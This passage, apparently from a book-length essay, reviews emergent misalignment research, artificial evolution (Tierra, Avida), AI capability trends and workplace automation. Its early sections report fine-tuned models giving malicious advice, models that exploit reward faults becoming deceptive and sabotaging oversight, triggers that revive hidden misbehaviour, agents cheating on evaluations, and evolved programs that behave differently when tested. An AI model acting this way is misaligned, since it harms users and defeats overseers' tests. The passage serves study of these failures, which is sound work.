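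The fine-tuned model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026) quotes its reply to a user who was fed up with her husband: "having him killed could be a fresh start". Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Misalignment is behaviour at odds with what developers and users want. Emergent misalignment differs from a jailbreak, which tricks a model into answering forbidden requests. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that an emergently misaligned model may still refuse a direct request for something harmful.

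The often-quoted rate of 20 per cent, against zero for the original model, comes from eight questions that the researchers selected. Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a rate of 6 per cent on a broader set of 48 questions, which the same researchers fixed in advance. The rate also varies between models. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports about 50 per cent for the later GPT-4.1.

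*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls that helped narrow down the cause. In one, the model received the same requests with secure answers. In the other, it received the same insecure answers, but the users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither version became broadly misaligned in the original tests, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause the change. Betley and colleagues suspected that the implied malice mattered, because an assistant that secretly gives people unsafe code seems to mean them harm.

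The contrast is less clear than it first appeared. Dubiński and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4.1 with questions formatted like the teaching examples. The model trained on those examples gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time, while the model trained on secure code gave almost none. GPT-4o showed hardly any such effect. When Nadaf repeated the fine-tuning on a smaller open model, the teaching version gave misaligned answers at least as often as the insecure version.

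### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, proposed an explanation based on GPT-4o's internal activity. They used a second network to split this activity into features, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Claude, and looked for features that had become more active after fine-tuning. The most influential one was usually active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature in the original GPT-4o made it give malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment.

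They infer that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text, including nasty ones. Strengthening a nasty character makes insecure code more probable, which lowers the loss during fine-tuning, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. In the notation above, those habits belong to u. The fine-tuning never measured them, but it favoured them because they were tied to something it did measure.

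The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. A score carries far less information than a complete malicious answer, so they suspect the tendency was already in the model and easy to trigger.

Nadaf tested this by finding, before any fine-tuning, a few directions in a model's internal activity that separated a reckless speaker from a careful one. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the reckless-versus-careful directions to the model without fine-tuning produced up to 45.4 per cent misaligned answers. This is good evidence that the cause existed before fine-tuning, but it comes from one model, and removing the directions also eliminated the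 narrow behaviour that fine-tuning was supposed to teach. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules and found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned overall.

Specification gaming may also worsen a model's behaviour outside the task being gamed. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment rose clearly at about the time models learned to exploit faults in their reward, and it did not rise in runs where they never learned to. Wang and colleagues had found a narrower effect. Models that learned to cheat on coding problems became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but showed no broad misalignment. If either result holds for commercial training, a faulty score for one task can spoil behaviour unrelated to that task.

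### Remedies that pass the usual tests

Emergent misalignment at first looked easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues trained the misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and the share of its answers that were misaligned fell to 0.1 per cent. Even training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the share to 0.5 per cent.

Dubiński and colleagues found that such cures can leave the misbehaviour in place under particular conditions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary helpful conversations mixed with insecure code. When a fifth of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time in the standard test, but 22.3 per cent of the time when told to format its answers like code. Fine-tuning on 10,000 good examples after the bad ones worked much better, but the request for code formatting still made misaligned answers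 about ten times as frequent, at 0.41 per cent.

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour appear acceptable or expected, so that learning it is less likely to change the model's general character. In *Shallow Beliefs*, it reduced misalignment to about the level of models that had never learned to exploit the reward. Dubiński and colleagues also found that it worked in standard tests, but that a model trained with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" could become misaligned when given an innocent instruction to be direct and honest. These remedies are still worth using because they reduce the problem, but passing the standard tests does not show that it has gone.

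### Better scores and human judges

The most obvious reply to Kauffman is that researchers can correct a bad score once they see what it produced, and much of the record supports this. In Lehman and colleagues' collection, the makers of the program-repair system eventually obtained properly repaired programs by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour. The designer Karl Sims scored simulated creatures by their average speed and got tall ones that fell over. He then let each creature settle before scoring began, so falling over no longer raised its score. But physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms first got a solution with all the atoms at one point. They corrected their model, got another physically impossible arrangement, and gave up the collaboration.

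In the successful corrections, the faults were easy to see and somebody looked at the behaviour as well as the score. Neither condition is guaranteed when a model produces more output than anyone can read.

Where nobody can write a formula for success, developers can ask people. They show a person two replies, A and B, and record which one the person prefers. From many such choices they train a reward model, a network that gives every reply a number r, usually by fitting

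P(person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

A lead of 2 points, for example, corresponds to an 88 per cent chance that the person prefers A. Developers then train the language model to write replies with a high r. This takes many judgments. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) cites about 300,000 preference pairs for the open model Tülu 3 and more than 1.4 million comparisons for Meta's Llama 2-Chat.

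Human feedback improves on a formula because people can notice faults they did not think of in advance. But it still produces a score that reflects what the judges were asked and what they could see. Wang and colleagues describe an internal version of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained against a reward model to answer every request, without examples of refusals. The model recommended suicide to vulnerable users who had not asked about it. Wang and colleagues think this unintended behaviour was probably a side effect of the training.

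### Adversaries and automated researchers

Designers can use adversarial tests to look for failures instead of waiting for them. But testing is a form of selection if only the variants that pass survive, and an experiment by Charles Ofria shows how it can go wrong. He was studying small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The copying speed eventually rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the surviving programs stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs. Ofria then made the inputs vary as they did outside the test, but programs survived by using their speed-up only some of the time, which gave them a fair chance of passing. He finally succeeded by tracking the speed of each line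 of descent in the ordinary environment.

METR worries that training a language model might remove only the misbehaviour that people can detect. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice, and could become more concerned if later models misbehave much less.

The best recent evidence for the optimistic side comes from Chen and colleagues, who used AI agents as automated researchers. They chose ten known failures, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and the invention of facts, and gave the agents small open models to retrain. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. For each of three to five tests of a given failure, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

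closed = (new result − original result) / (perfect result − original result).

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares (the n-th root of the product of n numbers). Shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of 0, so a method could not succeed by neglecting one test. A method also failed if it significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

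For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected also reduced the failures in nearly all simulated conversations designed to provoke them, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvement did not carry over when the agents optimised only one test, which supports using several different scores.

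The agents also did better than 28 experienced safety researchers, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers had up to eight hours to submit an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. Choosing the best of so many methods inflates the winner's score. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only through independent, normally distributed noise, the highest score would average about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value.

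Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Others imitated the format of a test in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the monitor that looked for cheating may have missed others.

In a further trial, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. About 2,400 examples raised the early version's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model after Anthropic's full training. This is impressive, but the score covered only ten failures.

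Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is unknown or too rare to have a test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that some safety research depends on judgments that are hard to check, so automated work could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. The August results do not refute this, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose measurable failures. The results do show that selection can often reduce a fault once somebody has described it and devised several good tests for it.

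### How far the guarantee reaches

Selection guarantees very little by itself. If a process always keeps its best variant and the score contains no noise, the best score can't fall, but it may stop rising at a poor level, as it did in some of Hillis's populations. A high score is also only as informative as the tests behind it. Sorting networks for 16 numbers can be tested completely, because 65,536 tests cover every possible fault, but few useful tasks allow this.

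For other tasks, fresh tests can put an upper bound on the likely failure rate. If a program fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So 1,000 flawless simulated flights would give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. To show that it is below one in a million, Hillis would have needed about three million flawless flights, none of them used for selection. Even then, the figure would apply only to the conditions he had sampled and the failures his simulator could register.

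Behaviour can change a great deal when conditions change. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. They asked it eight standard questions 100 times each and found no misaligned answers. With none in 800, the true rate on these questions was probably below 0.4 per cent. One question came from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the researchers changed this to a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned.

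## Whether the complexity keeps growing

The fifth premise is that the behaviour will keep growing more complex. In his 1948 lecture, von Neumann suggested that this depends on how complicated the first machine is. A machine below some minimum level of what he called "complication" can build only simpler ones, while a machine above that level can reproduce itself or even build more complicated ones.

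He admitted that nobody had clearly defined "complication" and did not say where the threshold lies, but he described a machine above it.

### A machine that copies its own instructions

The machine floats in a reservoir with a large supply of about a dozen kinds of simple parts. It has three components. A constructor, A, reads an instruction I and builds whatever the instruction describes. A copier, B, duplicates any instruction. A controller, C, makes A build the described machine, makes B copy the instruction, inserts the copy into the new machine and releases it.

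Let D stand for A, B and C together. Somebody writes an instruction describing D and inserts it into D. The machine then builds another D, copies the instruction and puts the copy inside, so the result is identical to the parent.

Von Neumann had the machine use its instruction in two ways. The constructor follows it, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The instruction therefore never has to include a description of itself, which would have to include another description, and so on without end.

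The same arrangement makes growth possible. A constructor of fixed size can build something much larger than itself if the instruction is long enough. If the instruction describes D plus another device F, the machine will reproduce itself and also build F. A random change to the description of D will usually prevent reproduction, but a change to the description of F only replaces F with a different device. The machine's descendants will build the new device too, even if it is more complicated than F.

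McMullin (2000), in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity*, argued that von Neumann meant this as a solution to the problem of how complexity can grow. People usually read it as a solution to the problem of self-reproduction, but McMullin argued that copying alone can be trivial. Von Neumann's solution was a family of machines, from simple to complex, that can all reproduce and that are connected by small changes in their instructions. On this reading, which fits the lecture well, he showed that machines can become more complex through such changes, but not that a population of them would, because nothing in the reservoir favours a more complicated F over a simpler one.

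### Three kinds of growth

A program can grow in size, in complexity of design, or in capability. Adding a thousand lines that never run only makes it larger. Replacing a clumsy method with a shorter one that handles more cases makes it smaller but more capable. Complexity of design is harder to measure than size or capability. Description length doesn't work because random junk has a long description, so a useful measure has to count only the parts of the design that affect what the program does.

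Researchers in artificial life call a process open-ended if it keeps producing new and more complex results. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) treats novelty, complexity and adaptation as separate but intertwined phenomena in such a process. An experiment can therefore succeed on one and fail on another.

### Parasites in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray wanted to start an explosion of diversity inside a computer. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory holds 60,000 instructions. Ray put in one program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. Its descendants competed for memory and processor time. Once they had filled 80 per cent of the memory, a routine called the reaper began removing programs to make room. Copying flipped about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions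 copied. Ray set no task and assigned no scores, so a program succeeded by leaving more copies.

Parasites usually appeared within a few million instructions. Ray traced how a single flipped bit could create one. The ancestor marks the start of its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. If the third digit of the first pattern flips, the program treats the start of the copying routine as the end of the whole program. It then calculates its length as 45 instructions and copies only those, so its offspring has no copying routine. Tierra prevents programs from writing in one another's memory but not from running one another's code, so the offspring can use a neighbour's copying routine. It reproduces quickly because it is short.

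Some programs of 79 instructions were resistant to these parasites, but a parasite of 51 instructions overcame the resistance. Hyper-parasites then appeared. When a parasite ran their code, they changed its record of its own location and size, so that its processor made copies of the hyper-parasite from then on. After hyper-parasites had driven the parasites to extinction, programs of 61 instructions evolved that could reproduce only next to others like themselves. Finally, cheats settled between these cooperating neighbours and took over their processors.

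Ray had designed none of this, and he described it as open-ended evolution. It is an excellent example of emergent behaviour, but the programs hardly grew. The parasites, the resistant programs and the cooperators were all shorter than the ancestor.

Longer runs produced larger programs. *Macro-Evolution* (Ray, 1995) describes runs of up to 2.86 billion instructions in which processor time was allocated without favouring short or long programs. Program lengths stayed in the eighties for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions, then jumped to between 400 and 800 within one or two million instructions. Ray had not seen programs in any of these communities grow substantially larger after that. When he favoured large programs, their length usually levelled off in the upper hundreds, although in one run it passed 23,000.

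Russell Standish then checked whether the longer programs also had a more complex design. Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, counted how much of a program matters to its behaviour. Tierra has 32 different instructions. If a program has ℓ instructions, and W programs of that length behave in the same way, its complexity measured in instructions is

C = ℓ − log₃₂ W.

For example, a program of 80 instructions with 32²⁰ equivalents has a complexity of 60, because the other 20 instructions' worth of space makes no difference. Standish treated two programs as equivalent if they had the same effects in contests with other programs. He could only estimate W, the number of equivalents, and even that took nearly eight years of processor time, spread over many processors.

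In a run of 6 billion instructions, program lengths rose from 80 to 526 instructions, but complexity did not rise. Standish sorted the programs into 26 types by behaviour. The ancestor's complexity was about 70, and no other type had a higher one. A type with 397 instructions, five times as long as the ancestor, had a complexity of only about 34, so length alone would have been a misleading measure of progress. Standish cautioned that the run was not especially long and that the figures depend on how one defines behaviour.

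### Stepping stones in Avida

Avida, a later system inspired by Tierra, also lets researchers reward programs for doing particular calculations. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used it to find out how a complicated ability evolves. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but not calculate anything. Programs that performed any of nine logic functions received extra processor time.

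The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. The programs' only logic instruction was NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five NAND operations, correctly combined with other instructions. The reward for a function doubled with each additional NAND operation it required, so the simplest functions doubled a program's processor time, while EQU multiplied it by 32.

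| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tried an average of 21.5 million different programs, compared with 12.2 million when every function earned a reward. EQU evolved at least once whichever one or two simpler functions went unrewarded, so no particular one was essential. But when none of them earned a reward, selection could not favour the intermediate steps towards EQU.

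Lenski and colleagues could follow every ancestor of a successful program. In one population, EQU appeared after 111 mutational steps. Of these, 45 improved the program, 48 made no difference and 18 made it worse. The step just before EQU destroyed a simpler function and more than halved the program's rate of reproduction. But when the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, 35 of which were necessary for EQU, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions.

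The programs clearly became more complex in design here, as well as more capable, but their length was again a poor guide to their complexity. The first programs to perform EQU in the 23 populations had between 49 and 356 instructions. Their ancestor had 50, so at least one of them was shorter than the program it evolved from.

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful intermediate steps. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps. This is a good answer to their biological question, whether a complex feature can evolve at all. It is less reassuring for anyone who expects complexity to grow without limit, because the researchers supplied the steps, and there were nine. A program that performed all nine functions could still become more efficient, but it would not be rewarded for any further function.

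Software for Hillis's aeroplane would be like the populations in the last row if it earned a score only for completing an entire flight. A language model's training is closer to the first row, because every small improvement in prediction lowers the loss, whether in spelling, grammar or facts about the world.

### Why artificial worlds stall

Tierra and Avida are typical of artificial evolutionary systems, most of which *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) still describes as having an initial burst of adaptation followed by stagnation. The simplest explanation is that programs exhaust a simple environment. *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* (Guttenberg and Goldenfeld, 2007) summarises earlier work on Avida, in which complexity rises until a program has absorbed all the information in its niche. In another system, WebWorld, species consist of features from a fixed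 list, and growth ends when the list runs out. Complexity can also be a disadvantage. *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra* (Standish, 2006) examined how the extra computation needed to copy a longer program penalises complex ones.

Guttenberg and Goldenfeld argue that complexity can grow without limit only if two conditions hold. The process must not favour any particular level of complexity, and there must be some advantage that an organism can gain only by being more complex than its competitors. They built a model, Foodchain, to show what happens when these conditions hold or fail.

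Each organism in Foodchain has a string of 2,048 letters. Four of the 52 possible letters are for attack and four for defence. An organism can eat a neighbour if it has a run of attack letters with no matching run among the neighbour's defence letters. A run of L defence letters always loses to a suitable run of L + 1 attack letters, so greater complexity is always an advantage and the contest has no natural end.

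Yet complexity in the model rose and then levelled off. Random mutation was one cause. Consider a run of L letters of the same type. A mutation to any of them destroys or shortens the run with probability 12/13, while a mutation to either of the two letters just outside lengthens it with probability 1/13. Harmful mutations are therefore more common than helpful ones by a factor of

(12/13 × L) / (1/13 × 2) = 6L.

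The factor is 36 for a run of 6 letters and 360 for a run of 60. Each extra letter gives the same advantage, so at some length mutation destroys runs as fast as selection extends them.

Guttenberg and Goldenfeld reduced this problem by adding gene duplication, which copies a whole stretch of letters to another place. Duplication treats long and short runs almost alike, and adding it made growth faster. But the ceiling remained, and its height depended on the mutation rate and population size. Lowering the mutation rate raised the ceiling only in large populations, because harmful changes can spread by chance in small ones. Enlarging the population helped less and less unless the mutation rate also fell.

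Their abstract describes the growth as open-ended. The rules allow this, but growth is not open-ended in any run they report. The model's organisms also become more complex only by acquiring longer strings of the same two kinds, and they never develop a new way of life. A system can therefore keep producing things that are technically new but no longer surprise anyone. *On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks* (2018) lists the failure to form new kinds of individual as a separate barrier, alongside collapsing diversity and complexity that levels off.

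### Changing the goal, or ignoring it

If programs stall because they have exhausted a fixed goal, researchers can change the goal. Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007), in *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, did this in computer simulations and found that populations sometimes reached a goal in far fewer generations than when the goal stayed fixed. Changing the goal can move a population off a local optimum, much as Hillis's parasites did. But Kashtan and colleagues measured how fast a population reaches a given goal, not whether it keeps improving afterwards.

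Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, removed the goal from the score. Their novelty search rewards a program for behaving differently from earlier programs. This can help in a maze, where a score based on distance from the exit favours a robot that enters a dead end next to the exit over one that first moves away to take the only open route. Novelty search soon stops rewarding robots for entering the dead end, because earlier robots have been there. It significantly outperformed goal-based selection on a maze task and on teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk.

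Rewarding novelty still requires somebody to decide which differences in behaviour count. Nature also does not reward novelty directly. For that reason, *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (2021), a workshop report that discusses Stanley's work, doubts that such a reward explains natural evolution's success.

Other researchers let tasks evolve together with the programs that solve them, or let any organism reproduce if it meets a very simple requirement, such as staying alive long enough. *Biomaker CA* (2023) describes both approaches. It also mentions Geb, an artificial world that counted as open-ended by some measures. But Geb's environment is so simple that it is hard to see how to extend the result to more interesting worlds. Passing a statistical test for open-endedness evidently does not guarantee that a system will produce anything useful.

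### Language models as a source of variants

Most random changes to a program break it. A language model trained on a large amount of code can propose changes that are much more likely to work, and since 2025 several systems have combined such proposals with selection.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues described in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), starts with a program and an automatic test that scores it. Language models suggest edits, the system runs the edited programs, and the better ones become the basis for further edits. One resulting algorithm multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. The system also sped up a calculation used in training Google's language models, which shortened that training by about 1 per cent.

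This was a small example of the loop Hillis had predicted, in which programs help to improve the machines that produce them. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues called the gains moderate and said that each turn took months. AlphaEvolve also works only where a computer can score the result. The matrix algorithm was an improvement because it did the same job with fewer operations, so success here did not require a more elaborate design.

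The Darwin Gödel Machine applies selection to an AI agent's own code. It is named after a hypothetical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues, in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), replaced the proof with tests on programming tasks. The agent modified its tools and its way of working, but its underlying language model stayed the same. Over 80 rounds, its success rate rose from 20 to 50 per cent on one set of tasks and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on another.

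The system kept an archive of earlier versions and could return to any of them. When the researchers made it build only on its latest version, it improved less. As in Avida, some ancestors of the best agent had scored worse than their parents. But people supplied the language model, the tasks and the procedure for choosing parents, and none of these evolved. The experiment shows that an agent can improve a good deal within that framework, but not how far it would get before it stopped improving.

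Chen and colleagues' automated researchers of 2026 worked similarly, but their variants were methods of training a model. People supplied the score in all three projects.

### What the recent trends measure

The record of AI as a whole looks very different from Tierra's. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, reports a 50 per cent time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with roughly 196 days over the whole period since 2019. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which is small compared with the sixtyfold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

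The trend has since become hard to measure. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how it counted cheating. The lack of reliable data above 16 hours is therefore not evidence that growth has levelled off or that the doubling has continued.

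The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 points a year that Epoch reports for the period since 2024, so the scores show no plateau. But the index is a statistical scale, and a steady rise in it need not mean that anything else grows at a steady rate.

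Both measures track capability, and capability can rise without a more complex design, as it did with AlphaEvolve's matrix algorithm. Some of the recent gains also came from letting models compute for longer before they answer, which doesn't change their weights. Nobody has a figure for large language models comparable to Standish's for Tierra. Getting one would require estimating how many other settings of a trillion weights produce the same behaviour, and even 80 instructions took a lot of computation to analyse.

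Because of this objection, we can't infer from the trends that designs will keep getting more complex. The objection weakens the fifth premise less, because that premise is about the complexity of behaviour. A task that takes a skilled person a day usually involves more interdependent decisions than one that takes three minutes, so the time horizon is a rough indicator of complex behaviour, whatever is happening inside the model.

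A more serious objection is that people drive the growth. They add computing power, collect data, devise training methods and write harder tests. In Foodchain, too, complexity levelled off until the researchers changed the settings. Someone who saw only the results of successive runs, each larger and with fewer mutations than the last, might have mistaken them for a single process that never slowed down.

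Hillis's loop would answer this objection if AI systems took over improving AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings behind the estimate. The company found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI.

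The two findings are compatible. Suppose that AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, and that the tasks have to follow one another. The whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

With s = 0.26, the overall pace would rise by a factor of only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, even if AI did its share of the work instantly. To double the pace, AI would have to make at least half of the work almost instantaneous, or speed up a larger share by less. This calculation is a simplification, because Claude also helps with work that it does not lead, and many tasks can run in parallel. But it shows why a rapid rise from 1 to 26 per cent could have little effect on the overall pace, while a similar rise from a higher starting point could have a much larger effect. If s rose from 0.6 to 0.85, the maximum speed-up would go from 2.5 to nearly 7, provided that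 computing power and the time experiments take did not become the new limit.

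## Relief from tedious work

The sixth premise is that emergent behaviour will relieve people of tedious work. A task is tedious if the worker finds it dull and would be glad not to do it. Only the worker can judge that, so a task that one person finds tedious may be another's favourite.

People often confuse tedious work with routine, unskilled or low-paid work. Knitting is routine, but many people do it for pleasure. Checking a long contract for errors takes skill and can pay well, yet many lawyers would happily give it up. Nursery assistants earn little, but their work is rarely monotonous. Whether work is routine may matter most for knowing which jobs machines can take over, but the sixth premise depends on how people feel about their work.

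### Wiener's factory and Licklider's diary

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), Wiener predicted that computers connected to sensors and motors would run factories in ten to twenty years, and that demand for workers who perform purely repetitive tasks would then end abruptly. He thought this might be good in the long run, because such tasks are "deadly uninteresting" and people need leisure for their full cultural development. But he feared that the change would first cause worse unemployment than the depression of the 1930s. Workers who lost dull jobs and could not find others would be free of the tedium, but not in the way the sixth premise promises.

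The computer in Wiener's factory would follow a program that stated in advance what to do for each instrument reading, so the factory did not depend on emergence. He expected some trades not to be automated, either because they were too small to afford the machines or because their work was so varied that almost every job would need a new program. His examples were the corner grocery and the corner garage.

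Machines with fully specified mechanisms had already removed a lot of drudgery. Dugald Jackson, who headed electrical engineering at MIT, claimed in 1933 that machinery had helped to cut the factory week from 84 or even 90 hours to between 40 and 48. Technology Review reprinted part of his article in 2015 as *The End of Drudgery*. Trade unions and labour laws also helped to shorten the week.

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) describes the tedium in his own skilled work. In 1957 he tried to record what he did during his working hours, but soon had to simplify the record because keeping it took most of his time. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours on calculations to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise, because no two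 experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. Once the results were comparable, he needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He was embarrassed to find that he often chose what to work on by how much clerical effort it would take.

Licklider's record of his own work is a tiny sample, as he acknowledged, but it shows that highly skilled work can consist largely of chores. Each chore was easy to specify, but they came "in unforeseen and continually changing sequences", and the computers of 1960 needed instructions for every possibility in advance. Spreadsheets and plotting programs have since taken over most of the calculating and drawing without any emergent behaviour, but the user still decides what to do next. An AI agent can make many of those decisions too. It learned to do this through training, not from rules written for each situation.

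### Tasks that resist rules

Dishwashers and mail carts that follow a painted line relieve people of chores by methods their designers specified completely. The argument for emergent machines is needed only for tasks that people can easily recognise as done but cannot write adequate rules for, such as collecting rubbish from office floors or sorting a messy inbox. The inbox's owner can see at once that a landlord's message about a leak is urgent and a message about the summer party is not, but any list of senders and keywords will soon misfile something.

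Handing over such a task saves time only if instructing the machine and checking its work take less time than doing the task. Let d be the time the task takes by hand, i the time needed to give instructions, c the time needed to check the result, and p the chance that the result is useless and the worker has to do the task after all. Delegating saves time if

i + c + p·d < d.

Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, writing the instructions for the machine takes 5 minutes, checking the result takes 15, and one result in four is useless. Redoing the useless results by hand adds an average of 15 minutes per task, so the total is 5 + 15 + 15 = 35 minutes, a saving of 25. If checking takes 45 minutes, the total is 65 and the worker would be faster without the machine.

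Checking that a task was done properly can take much longer than seeing that it was done. A glance shows that every message has a label, but finding one important message with the wrong label may mean reading them all. Saving time also doesn't always reduce tedium, because half an hour of checking can be duller than an hour of doing the task.

### What workers want to hand over

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from the US Department of Labor's database, all of which could be done on a computer. The workers first considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether they feared for their jobs. They then rated, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"), how much they would want an AI system to do the task if it could do so completely.

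The average rating was above 3, which means "moderately", for 46.1 per cent of the tasks, but only about 7 per cent of tasks averaged 4 or more. In responses of 3 or higher, workers most often cited freeing up time for high-value work (69 per cent). They also cited repetitiveness and the chance of better quality (47 per cent each), and stress (about a quarter). Many people would therefore hand over a task to make time for more valuable work, whether or not the task is dull.

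The more workers enjoyed a task, the less they tended to want it automated, though the correlation was fairly weak (−0.28). In arts, design and media, only 17 per cent of tasks had an average score above 3 for the wish for automation. One worker in that group wanted AI to make the workflow less "repetitive and tedious" but added, "No content creation." In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with the machine.

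Shao and colleagues also compared these wishes with what companies were building. They used a language model to match start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks, and 41 per cent of the matches were with tasks that workers had little wish to automate. But the number of start-ups per task did not differ significantly between wanted and unwanted tasks, so the founders seem to have ignored workers' wishes rather than gone against them. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 per cent of the use of Anthropic's Claude chatbot around the end of 2024, perhaps partly because few people work in them.

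The survey ran from January to May 2025, before most workers had used capable agents. It measured which tasks people thought they wanted to hand over, and they might feel differently after a few months of checking an agent's work.

### Twice the code, twice the reviewing

Software development is the best place to see what happens next, because developers adopted AI early and their tools record nearly everything they do. A developer usually submits changes to a program as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before the changes become part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each completed.

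| At the company | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a reviewer's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Active days per developer per month | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Share of activity outside normal hours | 7% | 11% |

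AI probably did not cause the whole increase in output. He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same month to remove the effect of company-wide changes, and their main estimate was that AI raised each developer's output by a factor of 1.46.

By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as the work of AI, so AI had evidently taken over much of the typing. Yet the developers worked slightly more. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had to handle about twice as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

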